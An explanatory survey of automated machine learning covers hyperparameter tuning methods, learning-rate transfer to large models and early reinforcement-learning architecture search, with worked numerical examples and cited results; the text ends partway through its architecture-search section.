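# AutoML, neural architecture search and meta-learning: a history of automating machine learning

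## What there is to automate in machine learning

Machine learning is the practice of getting a computer to do a task by fitting a model to examples instead of writing out the rules. The fitting is automatic, but people have traditionally done much of the work around it. They clean the data, pick a kind of model, choose its numerical settings and, when the results are poor, change something and try again. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, covers methods that automate such choices. Its best-known branch is neural architecture search (NAS), which designs the layout of neural networks. A related field, meta-learning, uses experience from many tasks to learn new ones faster. Researchers have worked on these problems since the 1980s.

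### Four levels of choice

A small network might sort colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, into ten classes such as cats and lorries. Its layers form a chain, and each layer slides small filters over the output of the one before it, an operation called convolution. A final step averages each filter's output over the picture and turns the averages into ten scores. With three layers of sixteen filters, each three pixels wide, the network has 5,258 adjustable numbers, called weights.

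Training sets the weights. The program runs labelled photographs through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the errors. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. This step is *w* ← *w* − *ηg*, where *w* stands for the weights, *g* for the gradient (the slope of the loss) and *η* for the step size. Training repeats this step thousands of times.

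All four levels of choice appear in that line. The weights are *w*. The step size *η*, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a value that someone sets before training and that training does not adjust. The architecture is the layout of the network, which determines which weights exist and how the loss depends on them, and hence what *g* is. The form of the line, "subtract a multiple of the gradient", is the learning algorithm, and another rule could replace it. Machine learning already automates the choice of weights, so AutoML and meta-learning concern the other three levels.

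Some writers use these terms more loosely. *Automated Deep Learning* (Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, 2021) refers to both "architecture hyperparameters" and "training hyperparameters", because a person or a program must choose both before training begins.

### Training, validation and test data

A network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs and still fail on new ones, so engineers hold some data back. Out of 60,000 labelled photographs, they might use 40,000 for training, 10,000 as a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and 10,000 as a test set, which they leave untouched until the choice is final. They cannot use training loss to compare the candidates. For instance, weight decay is a hyperparameter that penalises large weights to discourage memorising. Judged by training loss, the best penalty is always zero, because any penalty pulls the weights away from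 the values that fit the training data best.

The best validation score found in a search tends to overstate how well the chosen setting will perform on new data. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Hyperparameter Optimization* with a learner that ignores its data and guesses at random between two classes, so its hyperparameter has no effect. If a search tries 1,000 settings of this learner on 100 validation examples, the best will get about 66 right by chance. On 10,000 examples, the best would score under 52%. The overstatement grows with the length of the search and the noise in the score, which is why Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argued that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as freedom from bias.

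Inflated scores lead to a worse choice only if they keep the best candidate from ranking first. Suppose a search replaces its top-ranked candidate, a four-layer network, with a seven-layer one that does better on the validation set but worse on new photographs. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They measure it as the true error of the candidate the search currently ranks first, minus the lowest true error of any candidate it has ranked first so far.

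How worried one should be depends mostly on the amount of validation data. For *N* candidates fixed in advance and *n* validation examples, a standard bound guarantees with probability 1 − *δ* that a candidate's true error exceeds its validation error by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) apply it to 100 million candidates and 20,000 validation examples, and put the gap below 3.4 percentage points with more than 99% probability (the formula as printed gives 2.4). That is reassuring for large image collections, but with 200 examples the printed formula gives 24 points, which is too loose to be much use.

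The bound also fails when there are too many settings and they can be adjusted too finely. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) describes an extreme case in which every weight of a large image network has its own weight-decay setting. These settings, more than 50 million in all, are tuned on a validation set of 50 images. The tuned network gets every validation image right but does much worse on the test set, because tuning that many settings amounts to training on the validation set.

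### One problem inside another

Let *λ* stand for everything chosen from outside the training run: the learning rate, the number of layers, the width of the filters. The task is then

$$\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\; L_{\text{val}}\bigl(w^{*}(\lambda),\lambda\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{*}(\lambda)=\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda).$$

The goal is to find, among all permitted settings *Λ*, those that give the lowest loss on the validation data when the weights minimise the loss on the training data under those settings. The condition on the right is the inner problem, which is ordinary training. The minimisation on the left is the outer problem, which people used to solve by trial and error.

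*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula as the basic definition of NAS, with *λ* restricted to architectures. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same nested form for hyperparameters and for meta-learning.

Most of the computation goes into finding *w*\*(*λ*), because evaluating a single setting requires training a network. Training can use the gradient of its loss, but the outer loss usually comes without a gradient, only a score at the end of each run. Much of the research in the field tries to get around one or the other of these difficulties.

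### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) sorts methods by three components, and the scheme works for hyperparameters as well as architectures. The search space is the set of candidates the search may consider. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next candidate to try, and performance estimation is the way of scoring it.

Suppose the search space for the photograph sorter contains chains of one to ten layers. Each layer has 16, 32 or 64 filters of a single width, either 3, 5 or 7 pixels, so there are nine options per layer. This gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ten-layer networks, and about 3.9 billion networks including the shorter chains. Five possible learning rates and four values of weight decay bring the total to about 78 billion combinations. At ten minutes of training each, one processor would need about 1.5 million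 years to try them all.

This space is modest by the standards of the field. White and colleagues report 423,624 architectures in the benchmark NAS-Bench-101, but about 10¹⁸ in the search space of the method DARTS and 10³⁵ in that of NASNet.

A search strategy can test only a tiny sample of the candidates. The simplest strategy, random search, draws candidates without using earlier results. Some strategies alter the best candidates found so far. Others, such as Bayesian optimisation, fit a statistical model to past scores and try the settings where the model predicts an improvement.

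The most reliable way to estimate a candidate's performance is to train it fully and measure its validation loss. Faster methods include training for one minute instead of ten, using a tenth of the photographs, or reusing weights from a network already trained. Any of these shortcuts can change how the candidates rank. For example, a shallow network that learns quickly may be ahead after one minute but fall behind by the tenth.

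Separating search space, search strategy and performance estimation makes experiments easier to interpret. Dong and colleagues break down dozens of methods this way, including two searches of the NASNet space, one by reinforcement learning from 2017 and one by evolution from 2018. Comparing those two can reveal something about the strategies because the space is the same. If two systems also differ in their space, a better final network is poor evidence for either strategy. The division breaks down for one-shot methods because, as White and colleagues point out, their strategy and estimation cannot be separated.

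People design the search space, so it reflects their habits. A narrow space of sensible options makes the search easy, but Elsken and colleagues warn that it may also exclude building blocks that go beyond current human knowledge. The photograph sorter's space contains only chains, so no search strategy will find a network with branches.

### Two borderline cases

Researchers differ on whether choosing the number of layers is hyperparameter tuning or architecture search. Elsken and colleagues make the number of layers the first parameter of their simplest architecture space, whereas White and colleagues note in a footnote that searches which vary only properties such as depth and width, with the connection pattern fixed, may strictly be hyperparameter tuning. Depth is a component of *λ* under either name, so the formula cannot settle the question.

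Depth is best counted as architecture because it is part of the network's layout and, unlike a learning rate, it determines which other settings exist. The filter width of layer seven, for example, is a meaningful setting only if there is a layer seven. Such dependencies are common in architecture spaces, while in ordinary tuning the range of one setting seldom depends on the value of another. A search over depth is therefore a very small case of NAS, and all NAS is AutoML. The search is not meta-learning as long as it serves a single task.

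Learning an initialisation is the odder case. Training has to start from some values of the weights, normally random ones. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, instead learn starting values from many tasks, so that a few training steps on a new task suffice. For the photograph sorter the thing learned is a list of 5,258 numbers, which looks exactly like a set of weights. Its role is that of a setting, though: it is in place before training on the new task begins, and its quality shows only afterwards. In the nested formula it belongs in *λ*, and the outer loss becomes a sum over tasks:

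$$\min_{\lambda}\;\sum_{j} L^{(j)}_{\text{val}}\bigl(w_j^{*}(\lambda),\lambda\bigr).$$

Each task *j* has its own data and trained weights, but all tasks share *λ*. Franceschi and colleagues observe that the goal of meta-learning is *λ* itself, with the individual models as a means to it, whereas the goal of hyperparameter tuning is the trained model.

A learned initialisation is therefore meta-learning, not NAS, because the network's layout never changes. It also differs from ordinary pretraining, in which a network learns one task and then moves to another. In *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two on the grounds that pretraining has no outer objective measuring performance on the next task. They admit that a loose definition of meta-learning would include even random search over hyperparameters, but they exclude it largely because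 hardly anybody uses the term that way.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to threaten the project of automating machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with an example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. On each of three mornings, one predicts from the previous mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad bowls, and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged evenly over the eight sequences, every rule is wrong half the time, so "same as yesterday" does no better than "the opposite of yesterday". The general theorem extends this to all learning algorithms, averaged over all possible problems and scored on examples outside the training data. A companion theorem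 shows that no search strategy beats random search when averaged over all possible objective functions.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that machines cannot choose models well. They average evenly over all possible worlds, including those in which the past carries no information about the future, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues note that the labels in real datasets compress well, while random labels almost never do, and conclude that the theorems are no argument against automating machine learning.

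David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, does not believe that the world weights all problems evenly either. But he argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that unevenness alone does not justify choosing an algorithm, because one must still show that the algorithm suits the particular way in which the world is uneven. His example is cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data and picks the candidate with the best score on the part held out. Preferring it to "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst, rests on an assumption that he says nobody has formalised.

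The theorems imply that no automated search method can do well without assumptions about its problems. They apply equally to human designers, so they cannot show that people will keep an advantage. Most later systems build these assumptions into the search space.

### From the 1980s to 2026

Hospedales and colleagues trace meta-learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1987. By 1989 Miller and colleagues were using a genetic algorithm to propose network layouts, which they then trained with gradient methods. Proposals to train meta-learners by gradient descent followed in 1991, and the no-free-lunch theorems appeared in the mid-1990s. Dong and colleagues date modern AutoML from the 2013 release of Auto-WEKA, a tool that picks a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters together. Architecture search reached a wide audience in November 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le presented a version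 that used reinforcement learning. Finn and colleagues introduced their learned initialisation in 2017. Architecture search by weight sharing and gradient descent followed in 2018, and the first benchmark of pre-computed architecture scores in 2019. AutoML-Zero, an attempt to evolve whole learning algorithms from scratch, appeared in 2020. By 2022 White and colleagues had counted more than a thousand papers on architecture search in two years. Language models entered the field soon after, with AutoML-GPT in 2023 and AutoML-Agent, a team of language-model agents, in 2025. By August 2026, *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) had applied evolution to entire machine-learning programs.

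## Tuning hyperparameters

Methods for tuning hyperparameters differ in how they pick the settings to try and in how long they train the network under each one.

### Grid search and random search

Grid search takes a few values of each hyperparameter and tries every combination. For the photograph sorter, three learning rates and three values of weight decay make nine runs. Each added hyperparameter multiplies the total, so seven hyperparameters at three values each need 2,187 runs. Random search draws every value independently from a range and can stop after any number of runs.

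In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued that random search tests more values of the important hyperparameters than grid search does in the same number of runs. If the learning rate matters a great deal and weight decay hardly at all, nine grid runs test only three learning rates, three times each, while nine random runs test nine. Designing a better grid would require knowing in advance that weight decay was unimportant, and their experiments suggest that people rarely know this. They tuned seven hyperparameters of a small network on eight image datasets and found that between one and four mattered on any given dataset. The learning rate always mattered, while the weight penalty was important on some datasets and the number of hidden units on another. Eight random runs matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 runs.

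The success of random search depends on the fraction of the search space that contains good settings, whatever the number of hyperparameters. If good settings fill 1% of the space, *T* runs find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99*ᵀ*, which is 63% after 100 runs and 95% after 300. Random search needs many more runs when the good region is much smaller. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), James Bergstra and colleagues had already found it unreliable for deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, and got better results from methods that used earlier runs to choose the next settings.

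### Bayesian optimisation

The best-known of these methods is Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to past results to predict the validation loss of any setting and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function uses the predictions to score each untried setting. The program trains the network with the highest-scoring setting, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

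A common acquisition function is expected improvement: the average amount by which a setting would beat the best loss so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the surrogate's predictions follow a normal distribution, this is

$$\text{EI}(\lambda)=\sigma(\lambda)\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma)+\varphi(\gamma)\bigr],\qquad \gamma=\frac{L_{\text{best}}-\mu(\lambda)}{\sigma(\lambda)}.$$

Here *μ* is the predicted loss, *σ* its standard deviation, *L*<sub>best</sub> the lowest loss so far, and *Φ* and *φ* the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal.

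The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar losses. Suppose that before any run it predicts an error of 25%, give or take 5 points, for the photograph sorter at every learning rate. Let the correlation *ρ* between the errors at two learning rates be exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the number of factors of ten between the rates. The first run uses a learning rate of 0.01 and gives an error of 20%. The surrogate now predicts an error of (25 − 5*ρ*)% at any other learning rate, with an uncertainty of 5√(1 − *ρ*²) points.

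| Distance from 0.01 | Predicted error (%) | Uncertainty (points) | Expected improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3.2 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Factor of 10 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| Factor of 100 | 24.3 | 5.0 | 0.52 |

Of these options, the best second run is a factor of ten from the first, at 0.001 or 0.1. The surrogate predicts a higher error there than closer to the first run, but the greater uncertainty leaves more room for a large gain. If the run at 0.1 goes badly, the refitted surrogate will predict higher errors on that side, and the third run will probably go to the other. Maximising only the probability of improvement would work poorly here because it would place the second run right beside the first, where the chance of improving is nearly one half but the gain is negligible.

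Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) made the method practical for machine learning in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*. They replaced the usual correlation function, which they considered unrealistically smooth, and averaged over the surrogate's settings instead of using a single estimate. They also introduced expected improvement per second, which favours settings that train quickly. Their main test tuned nine hyperparameters of a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An expert's careful tuning had reached a test error of 18%, and the automated search reached 14.98%. The search chose a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. The comparison covers only one network and one expert, but the expert's result had equalled the best published at the time.

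A Gaussian process gets slow as results accumulate, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of results. SMAC, another Bayesian optimiser, instead uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and estimates uncertainty from how much those predictions vary.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), from the 2011 paper by Bergstra and colleagues, splits past runs into a good group and the rest, then looks for settings that are common in the first group and rare in the second, instead of predicting a result for each setting. If four of the five best runs used learning rates near 0.01, but only three of the other fifteen did, such rates score 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. TPE also copes well with settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the filter width of a seventh layer, which exists only if the network has at least seven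 layers.

### Stopping poor runs early

Another way to save computation is to pick settings at random and abandon the bad ones quickly. Successive halving trains a model briefly with each setting, discards the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) extended it in *Hyperband*, which by default keeps the best third each round.

Suppose there are 81 settings, and full training takes 81 epochs, or passes through the training data.

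| Round | Settings | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The five rounds take 405 epochs in total if each round restarts training from scratch, or 297 if the surviving settings resume from their saved weights. Training all 81 settings in full would take 6,561 epochs.

As with any shortened training, the ranking can be misleading, especially because low learning rates often start slowly. Two settings can be ranked safely only when each one's current loss differs from its final loss by no more than half the difference between the two final losses. Nobody knows beforehand how many epochs that takes, so it is unclear whether to start many settings with short runs or a few with long ones.

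Hyperband runs successive halving from several starting points, each with about the same budget. In this example it starts 81 settings at one epoch, 34 at three, 15 at nine and 8 at 27, and trains another 5 in full. That covers 143 settings for about 1,900 epochs, where full training would take 11,583. The last group is plain random search, which uses about a fifth of the budget and works even if early scores are useless.

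Li and colleagues report that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisers on a range of problems. Its weakness is that it doesn't use earlier results to choose which settings to try. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes how a later method, BOHB, addresses this by keeping Hyperband's schedule but choosing settings with a surrogate model once there are enough results to fit one.

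### Population-based training

Grid search, Bayesian optimisation and Hyperband normally return settings that stay fixed throughout training. Population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, changes the settings while the networks train.

Suppose ten networks train side by side to classify photographs, each with its own learning rate. Every five epochs, a program compares their validation scores. It copies the weights and learning rates of the two best networks to the two worst, then multiplies each copied learning rate by, say, 0.8 or 1.2. All ten networks then continue training. If each network has its own machine, the whole search takes about as long as one ordinary training run.

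The settings used by the winner and its ancestors form a schedule, such as a learning rate of 0.1 for ten epochs, then 0.08 for five, then 0.064. Jaderberg and colleagues consider such a schedule generally better than a single fixed setting. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), Li, Dalibard and colleagues applied the method to WaveNet, a network that generates speech.

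The copy step in population-based training favours whichever network is currently ahead, which can be a mistake. Lowering the learning rate tends to reduce the loss at once but slows later progress. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) tried 4,842 learning-rate schedules on a language model at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. They did not test population-based training, but their result suggests that it may cut the learning rate too early.

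### Gains over random search

The largest public comparison was a 2020 competition, which Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Each entry was tested on 60 hidden problems that combined standard models with real datasets, with 128 trials per problem in 16 rounds of eight. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and the top 20 all used a surrogate model.

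| Method | Score | Random trials needed to match it | Ratio to 128 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry (Huawei) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO (Gaussian processes in a small region around good results) | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Hyperopt (TPE) | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| pycma (an evolutionary method) | 78.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

All but the winning entry and random search are software packages run with their default options. A team from Nvidia combined two packages, taking half its suggestions from TuRBO and half from the other, and scored 92.9, well above either alone.

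The ratio of 121 makes the advantage look larger than it often is in practice. With the same 128 trials, random search covered 76% of the distance from a single guess to the best known setting, and the winner covered 94%. Random search finds a decent setting quickly but takes very long to find an excellent one, so the ratio depends heavily on how good the result needs to be. The competition also did not allow early stopping, so its results are not evidence about Hyperband, which relies on it.

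Prior knowledge also helped. The organisers had hidden the names of the hyperparameters. When they reran the entries with the names visible, several teams improved greatly by starting from settings that had worked on similar problems.

Few researchers were using these methods at the time. Turner and colleagues cite a survey of authors at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020. At least 80% of the papers at each involved tuning, but only 7% at NeurIPS and 6% at ICLR used anything beyond manual, grid or random search.

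*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares older tuning methods with language-model agents, using a newer benchmark based on a language model with about 50 million weights. Each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor to tune 14 hyperparameters. The default settings scored about 0.991 bits per byte of text (lower is better), random search 0.9873, CMA-ES (the evolutionary method in pycma) 0.9785, SMAC 0.9778 and TPE 0.9768. TPE improved on the defaults by almost four times as much as random search did, but still by only about 1.4%.

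Part of the difference came from crashes, since random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials and TPE in 11%. The order of the three leaders means little, because each method had three runs and the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. TPE did poorly in 2020 and well here, so neither benchmark shows which surrogate is best in general.

### Models too large to tune directly

These methods need dozens of training runs, which is impractical for the largest models. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the main phase of training a large language model often takes weeks or months. At two months per run, the 16 rounds of the 2020 competition would last more than two and a half years, and running eight trials at once would need eight times the hardware. Stopping runs early is of limited help, because the best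 learning rate for a short run is too high for a long one. Developers therefore tune small models and use the results to estimate the best settings for the large one.

Copying hyperparameters from a small network to a larger one often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the small network's best rate, the large one performed very poorly or its training diverged.

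A toy network shows why. Let the output be the sum of *vᵢuᵢx* over *n* hidden units, where *x* is the input and *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the weights into and out of unit *i*. Under the usual initialisation, *uᵢ* has a typical size of 1 and *vᵢ* of 1/√*n*. One training step changes *vᵢ* by *ηθuᵢ* and *uᵢ* by *ηθvᵢ*, where *θ* depends on the error. To first order, the output changes by

$$\eta\theta x\Bigl(\sum_i u_i^2+\sum_i v_i^2\Bigr)\approx \eta\theta x\,(n+1).$$

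At the same learning rate, one step therefore moves the 8,192-unit network's output about 32 times as far as the 256-unit network's. Dividing the learning rate by *n* for every weight would prevent this, but the weights *uᵢ* would then hardly change.

The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, treats the layers differently. In the toy network it divides the learning rate of the *vᵢ* by *n*, multiplies that of the *uᵢ* by *n*, and starts the *vᵢ* at a typical size of 1/*n*. Both sums then contribute about *ηθx* at any width, so a good value of *η* for a narrow network should also suit a wide one. Practitioners set up both models in μP, tune the small one by any method, and copy its settings to the large one.

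Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of the language model GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. They ran a random search on a model of about 40 million weights, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large model once. With the settings they found, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake and lower numerical precision. A translation experiment gives better evidence that μP itself matters, because settings copied from a model a quarter as wide worked well under μP but made training diverge without it.

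The theory behind μP covers width, but Yang and colleagues found that many settings also carried over, within limits, to deeper networks and longer runs. Weight decay and other settings that limit memorising did not carry over. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) has since strengthened the theoretical support for transfer across width. Transfer across depth remains harder. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a 12-layer image network worked for wider networks of similar depth but not for a much deeper one. μP is still in regular use where direct tuning costs too much. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), for example, uses it in all its language-model experiments.

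The learning rate also needs a separate correction for training length, but the size of that correction is uncertain. For ten times as much training text, the square-root rule of Mlodozeniec and colleagues lowers the learning rate by 68%, while the cube-root rule in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lowers it by 54%. Differences in how the learning rate changes during training may explain some of the gap.

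Zhou and colleagues take a more empirical route. They trained language models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights, at a range of learning rates, and fitted a formula to the best ones:

$$\eta^{*}\propto N^{-0.22}\,D^{-0.35}.$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, or pieces of text. Ten times as much text lowers the learning rate by 55%, close to the cube-root rule.

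Zhou and colleagues then compared the formula with μP, which they had extended with published rules for depth, weight decay and training length. The formula did better on models of 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. After a final phase of training, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with μP on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They suggest that newer architectures have less need of μP. Their models normalise values inside the attention layers, and the instability that μP is meant to prevent appeared only when they removed this step. The result does not show that μP fails in general, because the comparison covers only one architecture and any of the added rules could be at fault.

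The two groups also disagree about whether it helps to tune each part of a network separately. Zhou and colleagues tried separate learning rates for four parts of their model and found almost no benefit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided theirs into 13 kinds of part, with further adjustments by depth, and tuned several hyperparameters besides the learning rate. At 50 million weights, a model with the best uniform settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match one with separate settings. Ordinary random search and Bayesian optimisation struggled with so many settings, because training collapsed abruptly outside a region with a complicated boundary. The team instead made small random changes to the best settings found so far. These settings still gave a 1.32-fold speed-up when copied to a run with about 600 times the computation. The benefit shrinks slowly with scale, and the team does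 not know whether this is because the settings transfer imperfectly or because very large models gain less from separate settings.

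## Architecture search with large compute, and what it cost

Hyperparameter tuning adjusts a network whose architecture a person has already designed. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers at Google also searched over architectures, by training thousands of small networks and keeping the best. Each search used hundreds of processors for days or weeks, and one led to a long dispute about carbon emissions.

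### Reinforcement learning over architectures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote each network's layout as a string of numbers and trained a second network, the controller, to produce such strings. The controller is a small recurrent network that generates the string one number at a time, taking each number as input for the next. For every layer of an image classifier, it picks a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters. The string 3, 3, 36 stands for a layer of 36 filters, each three pixels high and three wide. With four options for each number, a layer can take 64 forms. The controller also assigns each earlier layer a probability of feeding the new one directly, so the networks can contain skip connections, which bypass the layers in between.

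The program samples a string, builds the network that the string describes (the child), and trains it for 50 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The reward is the cube of the child's accuracy on another 5,000 images. Cubing enlarges the differences between good networks, so near 90% accuracy, one more point of accuracy adds about two and a half points of reward.

As the accuracy comes without a gradient, Zoph and Le trained the controller with REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the score. Let *P*(*a*; *θ*) be the probability that a controller with weights *θ* writes the string *a*, and *R*(*a*) the reward of the resulting child. The expected reward *J* is the sum of *P*(*a*; *θ*)*R*(*a*) over all strings, and its gradient is

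$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta P(a;\theta)=\sum_a P(a;\theta)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(a;\theta).$$

The last expression is an average over the strings that the controller writes, so a sample of *m* children can estimate it:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log P(a_{k,t}\mid a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b).$$

Here *a*<sub>*k*,*t*</sub> is the *t*-th choice in the string for child *k*, and *R*<sub>*k*</sub> is that child's reward. The baseline *b* is a running average of earlier results. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate much less noisy but leaves its average unchanged, because the probabilities of all strings always sum to one.

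In a toy example, the controller chooses only the filter width, 3 or 5 pixels, for each of two layers. It holds an adjustable score for each option in each layer and converts each layer's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. All scores start at zero, so every option has a probability of 50%. The controller generates two child networks, and the baseline is 0.6.

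| Child | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Accuracy | Reward | Reward minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 80% | 0.512 | −0.088 |
| B | 5 pixels | 5 pixels | 90% | 0.729 | +0.129 |

For each choice, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 with respect to the score of the option the child used and −0.5 with respect to the score of the other. With a step size of 1, the score for 5 pixels in layer one rises by ½[(−0.088)(−0.5) + (0.129)(0.5)] = 0.054, and the score for 3 pixels falls by the same amount. The probability of 5 pixels rises from 50% to 52.7%.

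In layer two, both child networks used a width of 5 pixels, so comparing them doesn't show whether that width is better than another, and its probability barely changes, to 50.5%. Without the baseline, it would jump to 65% only because both networks happened to use that width.

The search ran on 800 GPUs at once and trained 12,800 candidate networks. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* that it took 28 days, which is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU.

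The best network from the search had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which brought the error down to 3.65%. They reported a gain of 0.09 points over the 3.74% of a DenseNet, a hand-designed network in which each layer receives the output of many earlier ones. But their results table also lists a newer DenseNet at 3.46%.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) |
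|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 7.0 | 4.10 |
| Searched network | 7.1 | 4.47 |
| DenseNet, 100 wider layers | 27.2 | 3.74 |
| Searched network with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 | 3.65 |
| DenseNet-BC, 190 layers | 25.6 | 3.46 |

Zoph and Le considered the comparison with the newest DenseNet inexact, because it saves weights by using filters one pixel wide and their network did not. Even so, DenseNet, which was designed by hand, was both smaller and more accurate. Among networks of about 7 million weights, the hand-designed one was also more accurate. People had also fixed part of the search's best layout in advance by choosing where to put two pooling layers, which shrink the picture, and grouping the other layers into interconnected blocks of three. When the controller had to choose how to shrink the picture, the error was 6.01%.

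The paper's results on text were better. For Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit a recurrent network applies at every word. Performance was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty. A network with the new cell and 25 million weights reached 64.0, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model, which had 24 million. A larger version reached 62.4. Zoph and Le also ran a random search on this task, and the controller's best cells beat it, but they reported no such comparison for photographs.

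### Searching for a cell

Repeating such a search on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, would have taken far more compute. Zoph and colleagues avoided this by searching on CIFAR-10 for a cell, a small block of operations, and stacking copies of it to make a network. A normal cell keeps the picture at the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. Because the design of a cell does not depend on the size of the picture or the number of copies, a cell found on CIFAR-10 can be used unchanged in an ImageNet network, whose weights are then trained from scratch.

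The controller builds a cell from five blocks. For each block it picks two inputs from the outputs of the previous two cells and of the blocks already placed in the current cell. It then picks an operation for each input from a list of 13, and a way to merge the results. With five choices per block, the controller makes 50 choices for the pair of cells. People still set the number of copies of each cell and the number of filters.

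This search trained 20,000 small networks for 20 epochs each, using 500 GPUs over four days, or 2,000 GPU-days (misprinted in the paper as "GPU-hours"). Zoph and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for their faster chips, the procedure was about seven times as efficient as the 2016 search.

The resulting network, NASNet-A, classified 82.7% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, 1.2 points more than the best published hand-designed network. SENet, a hand-designed network that was still unpublished, had the same accuracy but needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per picture, against 23.8 billion for NASNet-A. A version of NASNet-A small enough for phones reached 74.0%, against 70.9% for the best comparable hand-designed network. This is much better evidence for architecture search than the 2016 result on photographs, because the advantage held across a wide range of network sizes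 and on a dataset the search had never used.

On CIFAR-10 itself, the cell accounts for less of NASNet-A's success. The record error of 2.40% depended on cutout, a human-designed training technique that blanks out part of each picture. Without cutout, its error was 2.97%, slightly worse than the 2.86% of a hand-designed network of about the same size.

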